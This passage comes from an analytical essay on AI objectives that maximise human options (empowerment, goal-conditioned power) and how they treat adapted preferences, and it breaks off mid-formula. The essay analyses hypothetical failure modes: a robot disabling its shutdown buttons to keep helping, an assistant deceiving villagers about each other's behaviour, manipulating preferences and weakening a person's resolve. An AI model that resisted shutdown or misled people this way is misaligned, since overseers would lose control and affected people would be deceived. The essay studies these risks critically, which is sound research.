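In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant had a habit of waiting until its partner put an onion in a pot and then adding one to the same pot, even when another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following its partner gave the partner's choice more effect, which is what the objective rewards.

The partner was a program trained to imitate human play, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. They measured success by the game's score, so the assistant did well if it helped its partner do what the game rewards. In 2025 some of the same researchers applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code, and tested it with real programmers. They judged it largely by whether the programmers preferred it and whether a simulated programmer solved more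 of the set problems with its help.

### Does more effective empowerment mean a better result for the person?

Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem, their Theorem 3.1, that links effective empowerment to what the person gets out of it. They believe it is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is the average reward the person obtains, e is about 2.718, and β is the reliability number from the Boltzmann formula. Rearranging the inequality above gives a minimum for her average reward. For example, if β is 2 and E is 0.09, her average reward is at least 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

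The proof has two main steps. First, over a very long horizon, the woman's present actions have little direct effect on where she ends up, so they carry information about the distant future only by revealing her tastes. Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the information her actions give about her tastes. Second, under the Boltzmann formula, she chooses at random when all her options are equally good for her, so her actions reveal nothing. If her actions reveal a lot, some options must be worth much more to her than others, and she must be choosing the better ones often enough to gain from them.

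The theorem assumes that the person could eventually reach any state, and that every way of spreading value across the states is equally likely to be hers. The second assumption implies that no state is more likely to matter to her than any other. For example, a state in which the woman is in the kitchen is no more likely to be valuable to her than an otherwise identical one in which a cup is slightly further to the left. A similar assumption can reduce Arrow's method to counting options.

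Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work with other assumptions about people's rewards, but the objective would then need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value. The obvious way to learn which states those are is to look at people's preferences.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is limited. J is an average over all the tastes a person might have, so someone with particular tastes could do worse. The formula also gives only a minimum, so an assistant could raise a person's effective empowerment while lowering her reward, as long as her reward stayed above that minimum.

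### Goal-conditioned power

Neither version of empowerment refers to goals directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from them instead. For each of the many goals a person might have, the AI estimates how likely she would be to attain it if she had it. It does not try to find out which of these goals is really hers. The following year Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a similar measure from a list of axioms, citing Sen's capability approach as an inspiration. The formula is

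power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

The sum covers every possible goal g. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the woman is in the kitchen. C(g, s) is her chance of attaining g from state s if g were her goal, with a small deduction for each step of delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably.

If the woman could reach either the kitchen or the courtyard whenever she wanted to, C is 1 for both goals (ignoring delay), and her power is log₂ 2, or one bit. Usually going to the courtyard doesn't lower her power, because the calculation depends on the AI's model of what she would do if she wanted to be in the kitchen. In the 2025 paper, this model is a mixture of habit and deliberate choice. If habit would take her to the courtyard half the time even when she wanted to be in the kitchen, C for the kitchen would be 0.5, and her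 power would fall to log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits.

The table gives each measure's value in bits for a single step, with ζ set to 2. The second row assumes that she would go to the kitchen if she wanted to.

| The woman's situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-conditioned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors work and she uses them equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both doors work and she goes to the courtyard 99 times in 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
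| Both doors lead to the courtyard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She reaches the room she chose three times in four, and chooses each equally | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

### Why the formula has this form

To turn a person's chances into a single number, Heitzig and Potham require the measure to meet certain conditions.

1. Only the chances matter, and not which goals they belong to.
2. Adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
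3. Moving some chance from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain increases her power.
4. If all her chances shrink by the same factor in two situations, the situation that gave her more power still does.
5. If her life divides into two unrelated parts, her total power is the sum of her power in each.

They also require that her power rise smoothly with her chance of attaining each goal, and that a goal she is equally likely to attain in two situations not affect how the situations compare. These two requirements, together with conditions 1 and 2, imply that the measure adds up a score for each goal. Condition 3 makes the score grow faster than the chance. Condition 4 makes the score equal to the chance raised to an exponent above 1, and condition 5 introduces the logarithm.

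Condition 1 excludes any information about what the goals are worth, much as Pattanaik and Xu's first condition does for options. The result therefore again depends on how things are divided up, here on how finely the AI's designers divide the goals. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and suggest treating every possible state as a goal as one alternative. That would make the choice of goals less arbitrary, but the division would still depend on how detailed the AI's model of the world is.

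The exponent ζ matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses that have four different outcomes between them. Without the exponent, both would have a sum of 2, since the second person has a chance of one half for each of four goals. If ζ is 2, the second person's sum is four times one quarter, or 1, so she has zero bits of power while the first person has one bit. Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural choice. A person who could bring about any of k outcomes for certain would have a power of log₂ k for any ζ. If the outcome were instead picked at random from the k whatever she did, her power would be minus log₂ k only if ζ is 2.

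### When more options reduce a person's power

An AI that maximised a person's empowerment would offer her as many options as possible. Goal-conditioned power can fall when she has too many, because the AI's model of her behaviour allows for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can offer a person any number of options, each of which would attain a different goal. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a value of 1 for the option she wants and 0 for the rest. Her power is greatest when the number of options is about

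k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

If β and ζ are both 2, a person's power is highest with about 6.4 options. She would pick the option she wanted 88% of the time with two options and 60% of the time with six. Her power would be about 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. With fifty it would be below zero, which is less than with only one.

This result follows from the model of mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham did not test it on people. The formula treats every additional option as another chance to go wrong, however well the options are arranged. On this model, a library with thousands of books would give most readers very little power, even though in practice they would use the catalogue to find what they want. A more detailed model could include the catalogue, but its results would then depend on how well the designers had modelled the way people search.

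The same allowance for mistakes can make a robot check before it obeys. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B, gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value of her goal with each step of delay. By the 2026 paper's calculation, the robot should ask her to confirm once, which gives her a discounted chance of about 0.96 of getting what she wanted, compared with 0.89 if it obeyed at once. In the 2025 paper, which treated delay slightly differently, the robot asked twice. Empowerment gives a robot no such reason to check, because the empowerment calculation assumes that she could use her actions in the best possible way.

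For an AI that affects many people, Heitzig and Potham combine each person's score using a formula that gives less weight to additional power for people who already have a lot. With the setting they preferred in 2025, if two people each have a choice between two certain outcomes, no gain to one of them can make up for taking away the other's choice. They also have the AI choose higher-scoring actions more often, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one, partly because their measure may miss something important about power.

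### The key and the door

In an experiment in the 2025 paper, a person in a small grid was behind a locked door that she couldn't open. Heitzig and Potham gave her the goal of reaching a green square on the other side but did not tell the robot, whose list of her possible goals included every open square. During training, the robot first learned how she would act for each goal, then learned which of its own actions increased her long-term power. In all five training runs, it ended up fetching the key, unlocking the door and moving out of her way. It had a reason to move because she could not reach the squares beyond the doorway while it stood there.

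The experiment shows that the robot can work out several steps of useful help without a reward for any of them. Heitzig and Potham counted a run as successful if the robot carried out the steps that let the person through the door. As in the other experiments, she already had somewhere to go when the door opened. The experiment did not compare goal-conditioned power with goal inference or with either kind of empowerment, and the 2026 paper leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

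## Do option-based AI objectives avoid the problem of adaptive preferences?

Unlike the simulated people in the experiments with blocks and keys, someone whose preferences have adapted may not want anything on the other side of the door. An invented example with four places to go shows what each objective would lead an assistant to do for her. The numbers are hand calculations from the published formulas, not experimental results.

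### Unlocking the doors

Suppose that each morning a woman wants to spend the day in one of four places: at home, at a clinic, at school or in paid work. For years the doors to the clinic, the school and the workplace have been locked, and by now she wants to be at home on 97% of mornings and in each of the other places on 1%. She goes to the place she wants if she can, and otherwise stays at home. An AI assistant can unlock the three doors, and the question is how much doing so would raise its score.

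Suppose the assistant uses goal inference, estimates her wants correctly, and scores itself by the chance that she gets what she wants. That chance is 0.97 while the doors are locked and 1 once they are open, so unlocking them adds 0.03. If she had wanted the four places equally often, unlocking the doors would have added 0.75.

Empowerment depends only on where she could go. She can reach one place before and four places after, so her empowerment rises from zero to two bits.

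Effective empowerment depends on where she does go. Once the doors are open, her choice settles where she spends the day, so the mutual information for one day is the entropy of her behaviour:

0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits

With an exponent of 2 and no deduction for delay, her goal-conditioned power rises from log₂ 1 to log₂ 4, a gain of two bits, because she could now attain whichever of the four goals she had. Heitzig and Potham also mention a possible extension in which the AI forms beliefs about a person's goals and weights each goal by its probability. With this weighting, her power would rise from log₂ 0.97 to log₂ 1, a gain of only 0.044 bits.

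| Objective | Gain from unlocking, woman who wants home 97% of the time | Gain from unlocking, woman who wants each place equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference (chance she gets what she wants) | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal-conditioned power | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal-conditioned power, weighted by likely goals | 0.044 bits | 2 bits |

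The two women can be compared within each row, though a probability can't be compared with a number of bits. Suppose the assistant only has time to help one of them. Helping the woman with even tastes is worth 25 times as much as helping the other under goal inference, and about eight times as much under effective empowerment. Under empowerment and unweighted goal-conditioned power, helping either woman is worth the same, so these two objectives avoid the neglect that Sen feared.

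### Valuing a door by how often she would use it

Defenders of effective empowerment can say that the low figure is deliberate, since the aim in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is to help a person reach "the desired states, not all states". A helper that valued every reachable state equally might spend its time unlocking storage rooms she has no use for. But in this example the clinic scores low because she hardly ever goes there, which is also why a storage room would score low.

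Myers and colleagues could also point out that their objective looks ahead. If opening the doors changed what the woman wanted, her behaviour would change and the later days would score higher. They used a discount of 0.9 per step in their main tests. If each step is a day and her wants never change, unlocking the doors is worth about 2.4 bits in total. If her tastes become even after ten days, it is worth about 8.5 bits. If that takes a hundred days, the total is 2.4 bits again, because the discount removes almost all the value of days that late. An assistant would need a discount very close to 1 to count a change as slow as the one in West Bengal. It would also have to predict the change, and an assistant that has only ever watched her stay at home has no data for that prediction.

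*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant meant to write a programmer's predictable lines for her and stop when she reaches a real decision, because writing the predictable lines herself gives her little influence over the result. The assistant learned from programs that people had written to suggest the longest next stretch of code whose probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold. In a test with 18 programmers, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

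This is a sensible way to handle routine code, and the programmer can reject any suggestion. The woman's days at home are also easy to predict. If an assistant used the same rule with a threshold of 80%, it could plan seven days at home in a row before asking her anything, since 0.97 to the seventh power is about 0.81. It would ask a woman with even tastes every morning, so the woman who had adapted would get fewer occasions to reconsider. Ellis and colleagues did not propose their method for such decisions, but the example suggests that an assistant that treats predictable choices as unimportant could entrench an adaptation.

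### A custom that keeps her at home

The two-bit figure for goal-conditioned power depends on the assumption that the woman would go to school if she wanted to. If people in her village disapproved of women leaving the house, and she therefore acted on a wish to go out only one time in five, her chance of attaining each of the three outside goals would be 0.2. The sum in the formula would be 1 + 3 × 0.2², or 1.12, and her power would rise by only 0.16 bits when the doors opened. Her empowerment would still rise by two bits, because it is calculated as if she made the best possible use of her actions.

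Heitzig and Potham deliberately include habits and social norms in their model of behaviour. They could fairly say that 0.16 bits is the more accurate figure, since an unlocked door isn't worth much to someone who dares to use it only one time in five. Robeyns made a similar point about people who have a capability but believe they ought not to use it. The lower figure also gives an assistant a reason to do more once the doors are open, because freeing her from the custom would add another 1.84 bits.

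Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow norms that generally help people attain their goals. By the same reasoning, it would have a motive to undermine norms that stop them. Heitzig and Potham also warn that it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. An AI that maximised goal-conditioned power might have reason to exaggerate figures like the one researchers gave husbands in Riyadh. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its own model predicts.

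The custom also affects whom the assistant helps first. A woman free of it gains two bits from the same three doors, so an assistant with time to help only one woman would choose her. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's scores gives more weight to people with little power, but it doesn't reverse the order here because both women start with none. An objective that ignores how much people want things can therefore still put the most constrained person last if the assistant can't remove the constraint.

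The figure also depends on how the designers explain her behaviour. Suppose the doors are open and the woman is at home on 97 days in 100. Perhaps she rarely wants to go anywhere else but would go whenever she did, in which case her power is two bits. Or perhaps she wants each of the four places equally often, and the custom lets her act on a wish to go out only one time in 25. She would still be at home on 97 days in 100 and in each of the other places on one, but her power would be 0.007 bits. Only in the first case have her preferences changed. Heitzig and Potham take as given a model of what a person would do for each goal she might have, and her behaviour alone can't show which model is right. Somebody has to find out whether she wants to stay at home or is afraid to leave, which is what Khader asks aid workers to do.

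### Changing what she wants while the doors stay open

Now suppose that the doors are open and the woman wants to be in each place equally often. She then learns to want to be at home 97% of the time, perhaps from a series of videos telling women to stay indoors, like those Nussbaum worried about, or from a chatbot that makes staying in pleasant and going out sound tiring. Later, somebody locks the doors. Berlin's ruler could also change people's preferences first and remove their options afterward.

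| Objective | Teaching her to want home | Then locking the doors | Locking the doors without teaching her anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0 | −0.03 | −0.75 |
| Empowerment | 0 | −2 bits | −2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | −1.76 bits | −0.24 bits | −2 bits |
| Goal-conditioned power | 0 | −2 bits | −2 bits |
| Goal-conditioned power, weighted by likely goals | 0 | −0.044 bits | −2 bits |

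Under goal inference, the ruler seems to do almost no harm. The woman got what she wanted every day before the videos and still does after them, and when the ruler locks the doors she loses only 0.03. Kanwal and Tran argue that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Weighting goal-conditioned power by her likely goals produces the same result as goal inference, since the weights change with her wants.

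Empowerment and unweighted goal-conditioned power both fall by two bits when the ruler locks the doors, however thoroughly he has prepared her. This is a quantitative version of Berlin's point and a strong argument for these objectives. But neither measure changes while the videos are altering her preferences, so if the ruler never locks the doors, neither will ever reflect what he did to her.

A defender would answer that an assistant with either of these objectives would at least have no reason to make such videos. An assistant that tries to satisfy current preferences might have a reason. If the doors are locked and the woman still wants each place equally often, she gets what she wants on a quarter of days. Opening the doors would raise this to 100%, and teaching her to want home would raise it to 97%. If persuading her is easier than opening the doors, the assistant may do better by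 persuading her, much as Carroll and colleagues' assistant did better by soothing Alice's worries. Her empowerment would be zero whether or not the assistant persuaded her, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would have to open the doors.

This answers the worry that the assistant will cause an adaptation on purpose. But the objective doesn't penalize adaptation, so the assistant might still cause one by accident or fail to prevent someone else from causing one.

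Heitzig and Potham have a further defence, which is that their AI preserves a person's ability to attain goals she doesn't currently have, since they assume her goals may change at any time. If she wants to go to school next year, she will be able to. But this helps only if she can come to want school again, and the videos may have made that harder. Ruan describes an AI delegate that faithfully pursues a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it. This could happen even if she kept all her options.

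The designers could try counting states of mind among the things a person can bring about. Suppose a woman with even tastes could also attain a fifth goal, looking forward to a day at school, but could no longer do so after the videos. Her goal-conditioned power would fall from log₂ 5 to log₂ 4, a loss of 0.32 bits. Kanwal and Tran's framework allows for such goals, since it treats a person's preferences and beliefs, along with the state of the outside world, as parts of a changing system. But the designers would then have to decide which attitudes a person should be able to adopt, and how to tell whether she still could. They would also lose much of the original appeal of measuring options, which was that an AI could do it mostly from the structure of the world, without understanding what anything meant to the person.

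Effective empowerment does fall, from 2 bits to 0.24, when the videos change her behaviour. An assistant that maximised it would therefore have a reason to keep her away from them. The measure depends on behaviour, which is why it undervalues the doors of someone who has already adapted and also why it is sensitive to a new adaptation.

### Tastes that are not evenly spread

Myers and colleagues' theorem assumes that every way of distributing value across the possible states is equally likely to match the person's preferences. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which applies the measure to AI agents instead of people, relies on the same assumption. But people with adapted preferences are unlikely to satisfy it, because they tend to prefer what they have been able to get.

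Suppose the woman is at home with the other doors locked, and the assistant's only available action is to move her somewhere from which she can reach the clinic, the school and the workplace but not her home. Moving her raises both her empowerment and her goal-conditioned power from zero to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Her effective empowerment also rises to 1.58 bits if she picks one of the other places at random on mornings when she wants to be at home. The move raises the chance of getting what she wants from 0.25 to 0.75 for a woman who is equally likely to want any of the four places, but lowers it from 0.97 to 0.03 for the woman who has adapted.

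Under effective empowerment, the woman who has adapted scores 0.24 bits with all four places open, because she nearly always stays at home. If the assistant locked her out of her home and she spread her days evenly over the other three places, she would score 1.58 bits. On this one-day calculation, the assistant would therefore do better by locking her out. Nobody has reported an assistant doing anything like this, and the result depends on her choosing at random when she can't go home. If she always went to the clinic instead, she would score zero.

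Capability theorists would object to the lockout as much as preference theorists would. Nussbaum wants women to be able to leave the house and still have the option of staying in it. A simple precaution would be to forbid the assistant from closing any option that a person is using. That would protect the woman, but it would rely on her behaviour.

Myers and colleagues don't claim that the assumption is true of each individual. They say the spread of tastes could also describe a population of people with different objectives. On this reading, a woman who always wants to be at home would be no problem if others wanted the clinic, the school and the workplace just as firmly, because moving everyone would still satisfy three in four. But this works badly for a village where the same locked doors have shaped everyone's preferences. If 97 women in 100 want to be at home, the village's tastes are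 as skewed as the individual's.

Myers and colleagues' correction for uneven tastes wouldn't help either. If designers based it on the woman's present tastes, it would favour home, the outcome she had before the assistant arrived, just as weighting goal-conditioned power by her likely goals did. That would bring her adaptation back into the objective. If designers instead kept the assumption of even tastes, they would have no guarantee that covers her.

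A defender could instead treat the even spread as a moral choice. On this view, a woman's options should be valued as if she might have wanted anything, because whoever restricted her options also partly shaped what she wants. This resembles the official's decision to treat a girl as equally likely to want school or not. The position is reasonable, but it means the theorem's guarantee is about the wants she might have had and doesn't cover the actual wants of the woman who gets locked out of her home.

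### A novelist with the same numbers

A novelist lives next door, and her doors have always been open. In her twenties she tried a job and a course of study, then decided she wanted to write. She now wants to be at home on 97% of mornings and in each of the other places on 1%.

Measures of options can distinguish a fasting person from a starving one, the contrast that *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes as typical of the capability literature. Suppose the novelist and another woman both spend every day at home, but the novelist's doors are open and the other woman's are locked. The novelist's empowerment is two bits and the other woman's is zero.

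But once the assistant unlocks her neighbour's doors, the two women match on every measure in the table. Each gets what she wants every day, and each has two bits of empowerment, two bits of goal-conditioned power and 0.24 bits of effective empowerment. Combining the measures wouldn't distinguish them, because all of them are calculated from where a person can go, how often she wants each place or goes there, and what she would do if she wanted something else. The two women are alike in all of these respects, though they came to be so in different ways.

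Ruan contrasts a preference that a system has induced with a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. The novelist's preference seems to be such a commitment, but an assistant would have to learn more than which options she has to know this. It would need to know whether she understands what the clinic and the school offer, and whether she would change her mind if she had reason to. Sharma and colleagues do consider a person's relation to her own values, by which they mean deeper principles that guide her across situations. They observe that a conversation can disempower someone in their sense without reducing her underlying capacities, and measures of options leave out this kind of change. But the neighbour may sincerely value staying at home by now, and if she does, their definition wouldn't distinguish her from the novelist either.

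Defenders of empowerment can say that the assistant doesn't need to tell the two women apart. It gives both women options, keeps those options available and lets each woman live as she likes. Nussbaum defends capability as a political goal for much the same reason, and for the novelist this is right. But her neighbour may be left as Burchardt's sixteen-year-olds were, with an opportunity that her upbringing has taught her not to use. The assistant would have no reason to mention the clinic to her again, since her score is already at its maximum.

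An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would try to change how both women spend their days, because each would score 1.76 bits more if she divided her time evenly among the four places. If the assistant could influence what they wanted, it would have the same reason to interest the neighbour in the school as to coax the novelist away from her desk.

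## What do option-based AI objectives overlook, and does adding preferences back help?

The novelist leaves most of her options unused, but other people make choices that remove options, and an assistant that maximised their options could have reason to interfere. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Myers and colleagues call this sort of conflict perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, and they don't want assistants to stop families from having children.

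### Options that people want to lose

Suppose a couple could go on holiday to any of eight places, but to only two of them with a baby. Counting only holidays, their empowerment is three bits without a baby and one bit with a baby. While they can still choose whether to have a child, ten outcomes are open to them, or about 3.3 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would score highest if the couple never decided.

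Counting more than holidays would help, because parents can do many things that other people can't. But the conflict would remain for any choice that closes more options than it opens, such as the nun's vow. Heitzig and Potham offer a partial answer: delaying an irreversible step leaves a person with the power to decide for longer, so their robot would hesitate. It would eventually do as the nun asked, because otherwise she could not attain her goal. It would also help the couple, but perhaps only after asking several times whether they were sure.

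Adding a baby to the formula that combines many people's power causes another problem. Each person adds a penalty that shrinks as her power grows but never reaches zero, so an extra person always lowers the score. A baby, who can do very little, lowers it more than a capable adult would. Heitzig and Potham wrote the formula for a fixed group of people, and they expect problems of population ethics to arise when AI systems apply such measures on a very large scale.

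People also ask others to close options for them. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. Suppose she has two possible goals, a healthy meal and junk food. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, her power would be higher with both meals on offer as long as she picked the meal she wanted more than about 71% of the time. Below that rate, the assistant would have a reason to remove one of the meals, but the formula would not determine which.

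### Help that someone has refused

Suppose a deaf woman tells her assistant that she is content not to hear and asks it to stop suggesting implants. An assistant that inferred her goals would treat this as evidence about what she wants, but one that only measured her options could ignore it, because her refusal doesn't change what an implant would let her do.

This comes close to the disrespect that feminist critics find in talk of adaptive preferences. In Terlazzo's terms, the assistant might let the woman live by her convictions without treating her as an authority on her own good. But it would treat everyone this way. It would give the novelist's opinion of office work no more weight than the woman's convictions, so it would at least not trust rich people about their own lives while doubting poor people about theirs.

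Having an extra option can weaken a person's position, so the usual defence of option-based objectives, that nobody has to take up an option, sometimes fails. Suppose a woman's in-laws accept that she stays at home because the road to the factory is unsafe. If an assistant arranges a safe bus, they may insist that she go out and earn. The assistant could allow for this by predicting how the in-laws would react, but that requires the kind of knowledge about the family that measuring options was meant to make unnecessary.

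A person may also want to get rid of the assistant. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that a person can stop with two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it, unless the robot disables them. In most of the cases they consider, it would disable only the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. If it expected her to pause it too often, it would disable both, so the people who liked its help least would be the least able to switch it off. In one calculation, where her power was 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without, the limit was about a one-in-eleven chance of her pausing it each time she could.

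Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot would act this way only when doing so increased human power overall. Designers who disagreed could forbid the robot to touch the buttons. They would need this separate rule to protect her wishes because the measure of her options does not.

### Goals missing from the list

Goal-conditioned power requires a list of goals a person might have. Heitzig and Potham would derive it from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. This takes mostly statistical data and none about the particular person, and they expect it to reduce the risk of getting her goals wrong. It would help Jayamma, because equal pay would be on the list if enough other people wanted it.

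But if the data came mostly from people in her position, their shared adaptation could shape the list. Heitzig and Potham require every state in the AI's model of the world to belong to at least one goal, so the list can't leave out a state completely, but it can still lump states together. Suppose hardly any woman in a village has gone to school or had a paid job, so the data yield a single goal of "being out" that covers both. For the woman with the locked doors, opening the workplace would then add nothing once the school was open. With all the doors open, she would have log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, instead of two.

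Treating every state as a goal would prevent lumping, as long as the AI's model distinguishes school from work. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, partly because a convenient choice of goals or level of detail could lead to "wishful thinking" about what people can do.

A defender could add that a list of goals is easier to correct than a preference. Anyone can read the list and notice that schooling is missing, and a woman from another village could propose adding it. Adding a goal that nobody can yet attain leaves every score unchanged, so designers lose little by including many goals. But a longer list gives the assistant more ways to raise the score, some of them trivial.

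### Ringtones and schools

Heitzig and Potham's measure gives every goal the same weight. Suppose a girl can only stay at home, and her phone has one ringtone. Opening a school to her would add one bit to her power, while a choice of eight ringtones would add three if each counted as a separate goal. An assistant with time for only one of these tasks would choose the ringtones.

Weighting all options equally is also a problem when some of them are bad rather than trivial. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* points out that some added capabilities, such as being able to become a hitman, don't help people flourish. Heitzig and Potham's robot would be unlikely to help someone become a hitman, because their formula gives great weight to the power the victims would lose. But the robot would have no such reason to prefer the school to the ringtones.

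The best reply is that schooling, unlike ringtones, leads to other options. If the girl could later choose among sixteen kinds of work instead of one, the school would eventually be worth another four bits, and an assistant that planned far enough ahead would choose it. This would work in many real cases. But where no employer hires women, the school would lose most of this extra value, although Nussbaum would still want the girl to have schooling. The designers could instead give schooling a higher weight, but they would then have to decide whose judgment to use, as the official did.

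### Open doors that nobody uses

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* imagines a law that requires girls and boys to attend school until they are eighteen. The law might not give girls the capabilities lawmakers intended if people in their neighbourhood disapprove of girls staying in school that long, or if the school is hard to reach. Capability theorists use the term "conversion factors" for the things that let a person turn a resource into a real ability. These may be personal, such as being able to read; social, such as the roles a community assigns to women; or environmental, such as the climate. A bicycle gives people many capabilities in the Netherlands but very few in a desert.

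Goal-conditioned power can account for such disapproval. But if a girl could go to school and would go if she wanted to, the assistant would have no reason to find out why she and all her friends stayed at home, as with the novelist's neighbour.

Defenders can reply that low uptake is not a failure, since a capability is a freedom and people often have good reasons not to use it. Most eligible households in Hyderabad, for example, did not take out microloans. But low uptake can also show that an option needs improving. In West Bengal, far more women accepted digital work when they could do it at home.

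### Reasons to change people

A man who has given up drinking passes a bar every evening and goes straight home. Anyone could predict where he will be, so his effective empowerment over this choice is zero. If his resolve weakened and he went into the bar on half of all evenings, his effective empowerment would be one bit. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore have a reason to weaken his resolve.

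Myers and colleagues could answer that drinking would reduce his influence over later events, which their objective also counts. But with their discount factor of 0.9, if each step is a day, harm a month away would keep only about 4% of its weight.

Heitzig and Potham's robot might also have reason to mislead people about each other's behaviour. Suppose each woman in a village would go out to work if she expected the others to, but none of them expects this. If the robot told each woman that the others were going, and they all believed it, they would all go and the claim would come true. One could welcome this result and still object to the deception, which would also leave a woman exposed if she went and the others did not. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for such false beliefs, which would reduce the robot's incentive to mislead.

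Designers can also limit what an assistant can do. The assistants in the experiments moved blocks, fetched keys and added onions to pots, so they had little opportunity to influence anyone's beliefs or resolve. A chatbot has more opportunity because it acts mostly by talking to people.

People other than the user can lose options too. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that assistants trained to empower a simulated user reduced a simulated bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of computer-generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions.

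### Weighting goals by what people seem to want

Most of these problems arise because the AI ignores what people want, so a natural response is to put some preferences back. Heitzig and Potham mention an extension that weights each goal by its probability. This can be a middle way between their approach and an assistance game, because designers could adjust how fast the AI learned a person's goals and how fast it forgot them. The settings would range from never learning, where the AI would only widen options, to learning fully, where it would serve the goals it inferred.

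The effect of this setting is easiest to see in two cases. In the first, the woman wants to be at home on 97% of mornings, and the other three doors are locked. In the second, a couple's possible goals are having a child and remaining childless, and they are 90% likely to want the child. The goals start with equal weights, which then move some or all of the way towards what the people actually want.

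| How far the weights follow people's wants | Gain when the woman's three doors open | Loss when the couple have the child |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Halfway | 0.71 bits | 0.51 bits |
| All the way | 0.04 bits | 0.15 bits |

Full learning nearly removes the assistant's reason to discourage the couple, but also its reason to open the woman's doors. The halfway setting weakens both reasons. Designers would like the assistant to learn quickly from the couple and slowly from the woman, but they would have to know whose wants had adapted.

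The assistant could learn only from choices people made when the options were available. This would prevent the mistake about the closed clinic, but it wouldn't help a woman who still doesn't want to go after the clinic reopens. Letting the learned weights drift back towards equality would help a little more, because the assistant would then have a reason to restore options she had stopped using. But it would have the same reason to restore them for her neighbour who has always disliked doctors.

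Heitzig and Potham have not tested the idea, with people or in simulations.

### Options first, preferences afterwards

Heitzig and Potham also describe using power as a limit rather than a goal. The AI would rule out any action that it expected to reduce people's combined power below its present level in the long run. Among the remaining actions, it would choose the one that best served its user's preferences, which it could learn through an assistance game.

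An assistant built this way would have no reason to collect ringtones, coax the novelist away from her desk or weaken the drinker's resolve. The limit would also stop it from helping Berlin's ruler lock the doors, even if he had first taught people not to mind. But because the limit starts from people's present power, it would not require the assistant to open doors that were already locked. The assistant would open them only if its user wanted that, and the woman who has adapted hardly wants it. Applied strictly to one family, the limit might also forbid the assistant from helping a couple have a child.

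Designers could have the assistant open the locked doors first and then ask the woman what she wants, but they would have to decide how long it should wait before asking. If it asked the next morning, she would probably say she wanted to stay at home, and girls' ambitions in West Bengal took years to change.

Kanwal and Tran propose that the less sure an assistant is of what someone wants, the more weight it should give to keeping their options open. This suits a teenager who changes her mind every week. But a woman who has stayed at home for years gives the assistant very consistent evidence, so it would soon become confident about her preferences and stop giving much weight to her options.

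Nobody seems to have tried either order on people whose preferences might have adapted. The closest is the Lunar Lander experiment, but Du and colleagues told all the players where to land.

### Rules for an assistant's role

The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose could deal with many of the cases above directly. For example, villagers might agree that a health assistant should mention the clinic once a year, accept a refusal, and never mislead anyone about what the neighbours think. The assistant could follow these standards without calculating how many options having a baby removes.

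Negotiation may also be less affected by adaptation than a survey of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current training methods for confusing people's judgments about a particular norm with their overall preferences. The difference can be useful, because a woman who has no wish to go to school might still say that a school adviser ought to tell every girl about scholarships. Breakey relied on a similar distinction when he said that a person's adapted preference should affect how others treat her but not how a society distributes opportunities.

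However, adaptation can also affect what people think is proper. If most villagers believe that a decent adviser would not unsettle girls with talk of scholarships, that may become the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone concerned to take part, and an outsider might object to that standard. But including outsiders brings back the question of whose judgment should prevail. Their paper, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as a critical review and research agenda, does not report negotiating such standards with anyone.

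### A basic minimum, then a person's own plans

The capability approach already combines a guarantee with respect for what people want, and London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn it into a formal model of how an AI can benefit someone. They start from Sen's account of how people convert resources into functionings:

b = f(x; s, c)

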